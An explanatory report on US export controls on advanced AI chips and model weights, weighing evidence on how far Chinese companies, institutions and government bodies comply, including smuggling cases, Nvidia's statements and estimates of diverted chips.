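# Whether Chinese companies, institutions and government bodies comply with export controls on AI chips and model weights

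## What the controls require and what counts as compliance

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's supply of the chips used to train and run large AI models. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence for export or later transfer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. The US company Nvidia designs most of the restricted chips, and its rival AMD supplies a smaller number. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), China could use such computing power to modernise its armed forces, improve the calculations used in weapons design and run mass surveillance.

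The EAR place most duties on the seller, which makes compliance by Chinese organisations hard to define. When a Chinese company wants a restricted Nvidia chip, Nvidia applies for the licence, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains. No Chinese law requires companies in China to follow US export rules, and the Chinese government has not accepted a duty to enforce them. A Chinese buyer therefore complies if it does without the chips or obtains them without anyone in the supply chain breaching the rules.

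### Licences and the measure of a chip

Where a licence is required, the exporter must apply to BIS before exporting and describe the goods, the buyer and the intended use. BIS decides under a published review policy. It usually refuses a licence under a presumption of denial and grants one under a presumption of approval, while case-by-case review starts from neither presumption. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS has reviewed applications for certain lower-performance chips for China case by case since November 2026. It presumes denial for all other chips bound for China, Macau or another destination in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries.

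Licences carry conditions that can bind the recipient for as long as it holds the chips. The terms for chips such as Nvidia's H200, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The recipient must also screen its users so that barred parties cannot access the chips remotely, and it can breach the licence months after a lawful delivery if it fails to do so.

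Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip typically handles 16-bit numbers at half the speed of 8-bit numbers. The EAR list powerful AI chips under classification 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090, and the test for both uses TPP.

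Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the large AI models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 8-bit numbers. Each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the H100 and H200 the same total processing performance, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. It lists the newer B300 at about 54,000.

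If the EAR set a threshold on TPP alone, buyers could get around it by combining many small chips. Since late 2023 the EAR have therefore also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) lists the resulting limits. A chip is in the stricter category, 3A090.a, if it has a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92. The milder category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

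Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, around these limits. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 points below the lower limit of 3A090.b. Its density, about 2.9, is also just below the 3.2 at which it would have been controlled by the other route.

### How US law reaches a sale between two foreign companies

The EAR apply to an item wherever it is and whoever owns it. If a company in Singapore sends an American chip to China, the shipment is a "reexport" and needs a licence just as a shipment from California would. If the company instead sells the chip to another company in Singapore, the sale is a "transfer (in-country)", and the EAR can require a licence for that too.

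Many of the chips are made in Taiwan and never pass through the United States, so BIS covers them through its foreign direct product rules. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product made wholly abroad, without any American components, can fall under the EAR because it follows a US design, because engineers used US design software, or because the factory's machines derive from US technology. Almost every advanced chip meets at least one of these tests. But each rule covers only a particular combination of items, destinations, users or uses. BIS added two rules in October 2022 for advanced chips and supercomputers bound for China.

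According to the National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made chip that falls under 3A090 and the EAR remains subject to both when it is built into a foreign-made board or server.

The licence requirement depends on the buyer's nationality as well as the chip's destination. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply a controlled AI chip to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chip goes to a subsidiary in Singapore or Frankfurt. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) says this is meant to stop Chinese firms from obtaining the chips through their foreign branches.

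A Taiwanese server maker might sell machines with H100s to a cloud company in Singapore, which resells them to a trader in Malaysia, who ships them to a laboratory in Shanghai. Before November 2026 the first two sales needed no licence if neither buyer belonged to a Chinese group and neither seller knew where the machines would end up, but the shipment to Shanghai needed one. If the server maker had known of the plan when it sold the machines, its sale would have been part of the breach. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by choosing not to investigate. BIS also publishes lists of warning signs ("red flags") that sellers have to resolve before they ship.

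### Who can be punished

The United States can most easily enforce its export controls against exporters with staff and assets in the country. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. Reuters reported that one of the three is a co-founder of the company.

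A reseller in a third country has the same duties, but a US court can do little to someone who never travels to the United States or to a country that would extradite them. In such cases BIS can use the Entity List, which names organisations to which nobody may supply controlled goods without a licence. A listing needs no trial, so it can proceed separately from a prosecution. For example, the US government put Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, on a trade blacklist in November 2026, together with its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. Authorities had by then spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

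Before the rule of November 2026, data centres abroad ran little risk if they bought their chips lawfully and did not move them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule extends liability to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. BIS now treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs authorisation, even if the hardware stays where it is.

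The EAR also bind Chinese buyers, since they forbid anyone to buy or use an item knowing that it was exported in breach, but a manager who stays in China faces little risk from American prosecutors. The US can still put the company on the Entity List. This has a limited effect on its access to controlled AI chips, because suppliers already need a licence to sell them to a company headquartered in China. A listing does more harm by cutting off other American goods and making suppliers and banks cautious. It also does not currently extend to the company's affiliates automatically. BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed organisations in September 2025 but suspended the change in November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

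US law is thus least able to punish the party that gains most from a restricted chip. Much of the pressure on Chinese buyers comes through sellers and middlemen, who are more exposed to US penalties.

### The rules by date

The first controls on AI chips, dated 7 October 2022, created the classifications 3A090 and 4A090 and required a licence for listed chips bound for China. They initially covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which kept most of the processing power of its leading chips but exchanged data more slowly.

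A year later BIS closed that route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test and introduced a performance-density test and the headquarters rule. It also expanded the list of destinations for which exports need a licence to more than forty, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not on the list, and the National Law Review notes that all four soon ranked among the leading importers of advanced AI chips. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed.

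In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule's core was a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to every country and, for the first time, for exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The weights control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The term in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* is "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", where "dual-use" means having both military and civilian uses. The rule entered into force on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department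 of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which stayed in the rulebook without effect for another eighteen months.

BIS can impose a licence requirement by informing a company directly, without publishing a rule. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had done so for the H20, and sales to China stopped. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and the first were granted in August. The licence requirement remained in place, although accounts of the episode often describe the restriction as lifted.

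In late 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January 2026, wrote the decision into the EAR by changing the license review policy for exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

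The latest change is an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the effective date and 19 January 2027 as the comment deadline. The rule removes most of the worldwide framework of January 2025, including its control on model weights. It requires a licence for controlled AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the recipient belongs to a US company, and it restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Official texts from this period use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", but the new term implies no particular level of ability.

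The same transaction can therefore be lawful in one year and a breach in another. The table gives the position for four common ones.

| Transaction | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping an H100 to a company in China | Licence needed | Licence needed, denial presumed | Licence needed, denial presumed | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| Selling an H100 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Generally no licence | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
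| Selling an H100 to a Malaysian-owned data centre | No licence | No licence | No licence in practice, since the worldwide rule went unenforced | Licence needed |
| Renting computing power in that data centre to a Chinese company | Outside the EAR under BIS guidance | Widely regarded as lawful | Widely regarded as lawful | Licence needed above a size threshold |

### Four kinds of conduct

A breach is a transaction that needed a licence and had none, or one that violates a licence's terms. The simplest form is smuggling, which means physically moving controlled chips into China without the required US licence. Diversion is broader and covers any case in which a chip goes to a user or country other than the one for which its export was allowed. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege both, saying that servers passed through third countries and intermediary companies on their way to China.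 An unlicensed sale to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore is also a breach, even if the chips never enter China.

Lawful avoidance means obtaining computing power by a route that the rules in force at the time do not forbid. A Chinese company that bought H800s in early 2023 did this, and so did one that rented H100s from a Malaysian data centre in 2024. Both frustrated BIS's aims, and critics in Washington often call such cases evasion, which blurs the difference between these companies and smugglers. A company that studies the rules and stays inside them gives some evidence that it takes them seriously. Such a company, unlike a smuggler, can be expected to change its behaviour when the rules change.

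Whether past rentals complied with the controls is disputed. In the introduction to the November 2026 rule, BIS asserts that the 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China had always applied where a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies in violation to disclose it. But BIS had earlier advised that providers of computing capacity fall outside the EAR because they ship nothing to the user. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that officials doubted whether they already had it. Morrison Foerster calls the assertions about past rentals contestable. It is sensible to count older rentals as lawful avoidance where Chinese customers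 used half of the capacity or less and played no part in buying the chips, and to count the larger ones as disputed until a court or BIS settles the point.

Chinese companies can comply with the US rule by buying chips under a licence or by going without. The H200 is the clearest current example of licensed buying. The US administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by a committee of the House of Representatives. A company that takes delivery under such a licence and keeps to its terms complies with the rule. Going without is harder to observe because it leaves no invoice, and nobody outside the company knows whether it wanted the chips.

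Abstaining from buying chips looks like compliance from outside but has a different cause. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the US limits. Washington allowed the sale, so a company that cancelled its order was following a Chinese instruction, which does not show that it respects American law. The company would no longer hold back if Beijing withdrew the instruction.

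### Why "China" is the wrong unit

If Nvidia's reported sales to China fell to almost nothing in some quarter, the sales figure alone would not be enough to establish why. Buyers may have accepted that no licence was available, been told by Beijing not to buy, moved their work to rented chips in Malaysia, or found a smuggler. All four can be true at once, even within one company. Its procurement office might decline an unlicensed offer in the same month that its cloud team signs a lease abroad and the government holds up its order for a licensed chip. A single verdict that China complies or cheats would not describe this mixture.

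The actors also differ in what they need, in what they stand to lose and in what the rules ask of them.

Large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance buy so many chips that their purchases are hard to hide. They have business abroad, and some have shares listed in New York, so US sanctions would harm more than their chip supply. They can also afford lawful alternatives, such as leasing whole data centres overseas. AI start-ups such as DeepSeek have less to lose outside China and less money for long leases. Many rent chips from the large companies or from smaller cloud providers, and may not know how those chips entered the country.

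Brokers carry out much of the physical diversion. Some are Chinese, others are Singaporean, Malaysian or American, and a few are shell companies. A broker's conduct is poor evidence of anyone else's unless a document or a witness connects the broker to the final user. Brokers also respond to different incentives than final users do, such as the profit margin on a server, the odds of arrest, and how easily they can set up a new company after the old one is blacklisted.

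Universities buy in small numbers, but often through public tenders that name the chip they want, so their purchases are more visible than their share of the total would suggest. Several of the universities with ties to weapons research are on the Entity List. Military bodies face the tightest rules, because the licence conditions of January 2026 exclude military users and uses even for chips that BIS would otherwise consider licensing. A unit of the People's Liberation Army therefore has no lawful way to buy an H200. It can use domestic chips, breach the controls, or rely on civilian contractors that have their own chips.

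Ministries affect compliance more through their instructions than through their purchases. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, reportedly approves purchases of Nvidia chips one by one. Customs officers can stop a smuggled server or let it through. The Commerce Ministry decides whether American officials may visit a Chinese site to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. None of these bodies has a duty under the EAR, but each can make it easier or harder for companies and institutions to comply.

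## Four views on whether Chinese actors will comply

Researchers, legislators, governments and chip companies explain Chinese actors' conduct in four main ways. Some hold that large-scale evasion occurs because it is profitable and the authorities catch few of the people involved. Others think that leading Chinese companies mostly keep to the letter of the rules and make full use of the gaps. A third view is that the companies follow Beijing, which rejects the controls. The fourth is Nvidia's, which long maintained that hardly any of its chips were diverted. The first view favours more policing, the second better drafting of the rules, the third dealing with Beijing, and the fourth more sales.

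### Evasion pays and enforcement is thin

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed case that evasion is large-scale. They conclude that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly, and they give four reasons.

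China has a long record of acquiring American technology despite export restrictions, and penalties have rarely followed. Chinese AI developers also have a strong motive to evade the controls, because Nvidia's restricted chips are faster, more plentiful and better supported by software than the chips they can lawfully buy. Developers used Chinese chips to train only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025. Six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips.

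These reasons differ in strength. The figure on training shows that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips, but they could have bought them lawfully before a rule changed or rented them abroad. The listings imply a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but two sellers may advertise the same servers, and some may advertise servers they do not yet have. Grunewald and Fist themselves call these data patchy and probably unreliable. The news reports are better evidence, since several describe particular orders with a price and a quantity. Grunewald and Fist extrapolate from such cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

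They attribute the scale of smuggling partly to underfunding at BIS, whose enforcement budget fell in real terms while its duties grew. Smugglers probably made about $140 million in three reported cases, while BIS's budget for export enforcement is roughly $55 million a year. If smugglers respond to profit and risk, smuggling should grow when lawful supply tightens and shrink when inspections, rewards for informants or chip tracking make it riskier.

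Members of Congress from both parties agree with much of this view. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the opening statements from the hearing of 3 December 2026. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that companies and individuals use "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" to evade or violate the controls. He treated renting computing power and smuggling servers as parts of the same problem, although much of the renting may have been lawful. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, put more of the blame on Nvidia and on the Commerce Department, which she said had cleared Nvidia's exports and reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed.

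Warren had set out the legal side of her argument in a June letter to Nvidia, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. She pointed out that BIS can treat a seller's deliberate ignorance of warning signs as an aggravating factor. US officials see such a sign in the Super Micro case, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. The servers' declared buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company that lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run them. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans for growth in a friendly country are an opportunity for America and no reason for suspicion. Grunewald and Fist want more money for BIS, but if Warren is right, much of the weakness is in sellers' checks on their buyers.

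### Companies keep to the letter of the rules

Rented computing most clearly supports the view that the wording of the rules matters more than their enforcement. Before November 2026, an Nvidia chip could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. If the Thai operator had obtained the chips lawfully and Moonshot had no part in buying them, the arrangement may have broken no rule.

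Chinese purchases had followed the wording of the controls before. Companies bought the A800 and H800 while those chips fell outside the thresholds, and later the H20. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that China imported H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s before the April 2025 restriction. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025. That share is high, but legal imports and Chinese production would account for the other two thirds, and the estimate excludes computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, however, smuggled chips would be the majority.

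A large company has good reason to behave this way, because it has foreign business to lose and chips in authorised data centres come with the manufacturer's support. It should therefore change its behaviour soon after the rules change, and extra inspectors should find little wrong with its own purchases. The rule of November 2026 will test this view. It gave overseas data centres that serve Chinese AI companies 90 days to obtain licences, according to a Reuters report cited by the Global Times. If the view is right, rentals that need a licence and don't get one will end, and the companies will make do with Chinese chips or less computing power rather than turn to smugglers on any scale.

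Some allegations concern companies that this view describes as careful. Warren's letter cites press reports that chips sold to OBON went to Alibaba. The technology publication The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had developed a model with thousands of chips that smugglers dismantled abroad and brought into China. No court has established either claim. A single proven case would not disprove the claim that large companies mostly comply, but it would weaken the argument that their foreign business keeps them within the law.

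### Companies follow Beijing

The Chinese government objects to the new American rule on grounds of both law and motive. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reported the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun's response at a press conference on 17 November 2026. He accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", abusing export controls and interfering in China's normal trade and technological cooperation with other countries. He called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

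Beijing usually calls the application of US law to foreigners outside US territory "long-arm jurisdiction". The objection has some force in the case of the rented data centre. A Malaysian company may own chips made in Taiwan and rent them to a customer in China. Neither party is American and nothing crosses an American border, but the United States can still require a licence because the chips' design is American. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the Global Times that Washington was turning domestic export controls into "extraterritorial control over global digital infrastructure". He added that the rule exempts eligible US companies, which suggested to him that it also serves American commercial interests.

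Beijing also complains of bad faith. Guo said that the rule went against understandings between the two governments and harmed the legitimate rights of Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry also said the rule went against those understandings, asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that Washington could redefine any normal commercial channel as a "security loophole". There is some support for his claim, since BIS closed off the H800, the H20 and rented computing after Chinese companies had come to rely on them. A company that expects its next lawful route to be closed too gains less from complying.

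The American answer is that controls ending at the US border would be useless, because any buyer could order through a third country. The Chinese objection is also weaker when the United States refuses to export from its own territory, since states ordinarily control their own trade. Guo spoke of the "abuse" of export controls and did not reject them altogether.

If the American rules are an unlawful intrusion, a Chinese company has no duty to obey them and may follow them or not as suits its business, though neither ministry told companies to ignore them. Chinese law leaves companies that choice because, as Epoch AI notes, selling controlled chips is legal inside China. According to GZERO Media, public records show Chinese universities and research institutes acquiring restricted Nvidia chips as late as November 2026. These buyers would probably be less open about it if they feared punishment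 at home.

The best evidence that Beijing's wishes also govern purchases comes from the H200. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025) reported that Huang said he did not know whether China would accept the chip even if Washington allowed it. Washington did allow it, but by late May 2026 Nvidia had delivered none, according to Techstrong IT, and Beijing had reportedly told companies to give priority to chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. If this pattern holds, American concessions will lead to few sales unless Beijing wants them, and purchases could rise quickly if it changes its mind. The pattern is less informative about smuggling, because buyers who use brokers don't need a ministry's approval.

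### Nvidia's case that diversion is marginal

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Taipei in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted into China (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He said Nvidia's newest system held 72 AI chips and weighed nearly two tons, so nobody would carry it off in a backpack. He also said customers knew that diversion was forbidden and monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying. At the end of April, the AI developer Anthropic had described smugglers hiding chips in false pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales", according to Fortune.

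Nvidia argues more convincingly that smuggled chips are hard to use after delivery. An AI data centre needs matched networking, current software and a supply of replacement parts, and Nvidia supports only authorised products. In July 2025 the company called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that such projects were a dead end.

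Nvidia also disputes that Chinese buyers have a motive to smuggle. In May 2025 Huang called the controls a "failure" and said that Chinese researchers would use their own, second-best chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang criticizes US curbs on AI chip sales* (2025). The company has since said that Huawei's progress leaves Chinese buyers with no need to smuggle. If so, smuggling should be small and shrinking, few large clusters should run on smuggled chips, and lawful sales should replace most of the smuggling that remains.

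The argument about size applies to the two-ton rack but not to smaller machines. Tom's Hardware reported that smugglers prefer servers with eight chips because they are easier to move. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 AI servers into China. The New York Times reported that the operation used forklifts and shipping containers. A smuggled server is less useful without support, but Chinese buyers evidently still expect it to work. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) put the price of a server with B300 chips on China's grey market at about $1 million, nearly double the US list price.

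The evidence on motive is more favourable to Nvidia. Epoch AI found that grey-market demand appeared to fall when Washington reopened sales of the H20 in July 2025, though it could not tell whether demand recovered after Beijing restricted imports of the chip. The claim about Huawei is harder to accept. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that Chinese AI companies still trained their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. If Huawei's chips were good enough to end smuggling, they would also remove much of the demand for the lawful sales that Nvidia wants. Nvidia has a large commercial interest in selling to China, which, including Hong Kong, supplied about 9 per cent of its revenue in the 2026 financial year, down from 13 per cent the year before.

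### How Jensen Huang's account changed

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Singapore had already charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million, in a case that the media linked to Nvidia chips. The charges did not prove diversion, but they made Huang's claim hard to defend.

Huang went further that November, telling Bloomberg that Nvidia had "chased down every single concern" and had repeatedly tested and sampled data centres around the world without finding diversion, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In December the company said it had seen nothing to substantiate reports of "phantom datacenters", which smugglers supposedly built to pass inspection and then took apart.

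Nvidia's denials softened in 2026, after the charges in the Super Micro case, from no diversion to very little. Huang said in May that he hoped Super Micro would improve its compliance and prevent a recurrence. International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Changes Its Tune on China Chip Smuggling* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying in October that "government and media have found insignificant diversion". Huang remained certain about Megaspeed, however. He told Bloomberg on 29 October that Nvidia had studied where Megaspeed installed its chips and had "counted every one", according to International Business Times UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'*.

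Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He says he does not believe she was a spy, and China denies that she was. Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later, after the White House intervened. On 1 December he answered questions behind closed doors in the House of Representatives for nearly twelve hours, and participants gave different accounts of what he conceded. The Foreign Affairs Committee said he called smuggling a "complex problem" and would not say whether he stood by his earlier denials. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had gone to China (Republic World, *Huang Admitted Chip Diversion to China Under Oath, Flags White House Intervention*).

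Two days later he publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times, *'I need to be more careful'*, 2026). He said the leak was far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", and that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology. He also said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

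Huang's testimony about inspections undermines the earlier assurances more than the admission does. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to examine its shipments, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months. Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want every box inspected. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to. This happened in June 2025, five months before Huang described the worldwide checks and sixteen months before he said Nvidia had counted every chip. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap is hard to reconcile with a complete count, though it does not prove that the rest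 went to China.

Warren accused Huang of lying. Huang answered that his statements had been truthful and that Nvidia had not believed, based on its investigations at the time, that Megaspeed diverted chips. He also testified that he learned of the sales ban only "sometime later" and could not recall when, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Dan Traficonte, who studies US–Chinese technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that a customer could have deceived Nvidia despite its best efforts. Whatever Huang knew, his admission is credible because it was against his company's interest, but it reveals little about scale because he gave no figure.

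Huang has also changed his proposed remedy. In 2025 he relied on customers to monitor themselves. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Nvidia now requires customers to use software that tracks chips, and that Huang told senators "no company alone can stop smuggling". He now wants industry and government to work together, which is close to what Grunewald and Fist recommended.

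### Where the views are compatible

Despite their public dispute, CNAS and Nvidia both think the shortage of lawful chips creates the demand for smuggled ones. They disagree about what to do, because more lawful sales would reduce the number of breaches but also give China the computing power that the controls are meant to withhold.

Leading Chinese companies could also stay within the rules while smuggling continues on a large scale, because brokers and small buyers might account for most breaches. In one route in the CNAS model, real cloud companies in third countries buy chips in bulk and send some to China. Such a company could lawfully rent the rest to a Chinese customer who does not know about the smuggling.

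Beijing's influence can coexist with the other motives. Beijing can stop a licensed order from Alibaba and leave alone a university's purchase from a broker, and both buyers would be acting within what their government allows. The views conflict only in their stronger forms. If Chinese companies looked to Beijing alone, the wording of American rules would matter only through its effect on sellers, yet companies have spent heavily on chips designed around that wording. The stronger forms also disagree about whether smuggling supplies a large or an insignificant share of China's computing power.

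### The questions that divide them

CNAS and Nvidia disagree most directly about the amount of smuggling. Huang's testimony has shifted the argument from whether smuggling occurs to whether the smuggled chips number in the thousands or the hundreds of thousands. The effect of licensed sales on smuggling depends on why buyers turn to brokers. Licensed sales should reduce smuggling if buyers cannot get good chips legally, provided Beijing lets the chips in, but will reduce it less if buyers want chips more powerful than any Washington will license.

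It also matters who uses the smuggled chips, but indictments tend to describe brokers and shell companies in more detail than the final buyers. Evidence that large technology companies knowingly took smuggled servers would count heavily against the view that they follow the letter of the rules, while a trade confined to small firms and universities would fit that view well. The restriction on rented computing will also test this view, because companies that lose access to foreign data centres must apply for licences, use Chinese chips, make do with less computing power or buy from smugglers.

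Beijing's aims are unclear from its public statements. It may want Chinese companies to depend on Huawei as soon as possible, or it may want them to obtain every Nvidia chip they can while it promotes Huawei in public. Customs seizures and the treatment of companies caught with smuggled servers would help show which. It is also unclear whether punishment deters smuggling. Prosecutions and blacklistings increased in 2026, and so did the price of smuggled servers. Higher prices could mean that the risk has driven some smugglers out of the trade, or that smuggling has become more profitable for those who remain.

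## How many chips reach China in breach of the rules

Nobody has counted the controlled AI chips in China. The published totals come from models built on court papers, press reports and assumptions. The most detailed model is Epoch AI's, from April 2026. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second, so an older A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a newer B200 as about two and a half.

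Public documents alone support a far smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips. It thinks these findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in documents, and smugglers have good reason to keep them out. According to CNAS, some smugglers relabel shipments as tea or toys. Estimates in the hundreds of thousands therefore depend on how modellers extrapolate from documented cases to undocumented ones.

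### A tally of alleged cases

Epoch AI calculates the number of smuggled chips in two separate ways. One calculation starts with chips that allegedly left the lawful supply chain outside China, and the other starts with the dealers who sell chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The first calculation uses a database of a dozen alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. It leaves out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Nearly nine tenths of that computing power comes from two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000). The other ten range from six A100s linked to a college student to about 10,000 chips linked to the company Aperia.

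The evidence is much better for some cases than others. A plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, but they explicitly trace only $510 million of that to China. They also allege that most of the servers went on to China, since the front company could not have stored or used so many. The Megaspeed figure is weaker, since it is only the gap between the company's imports and Nvidia's count.

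To allow for these doubts, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips did. It then reduces the total, assuming that about 80 per cent of what is alleged is accurate.

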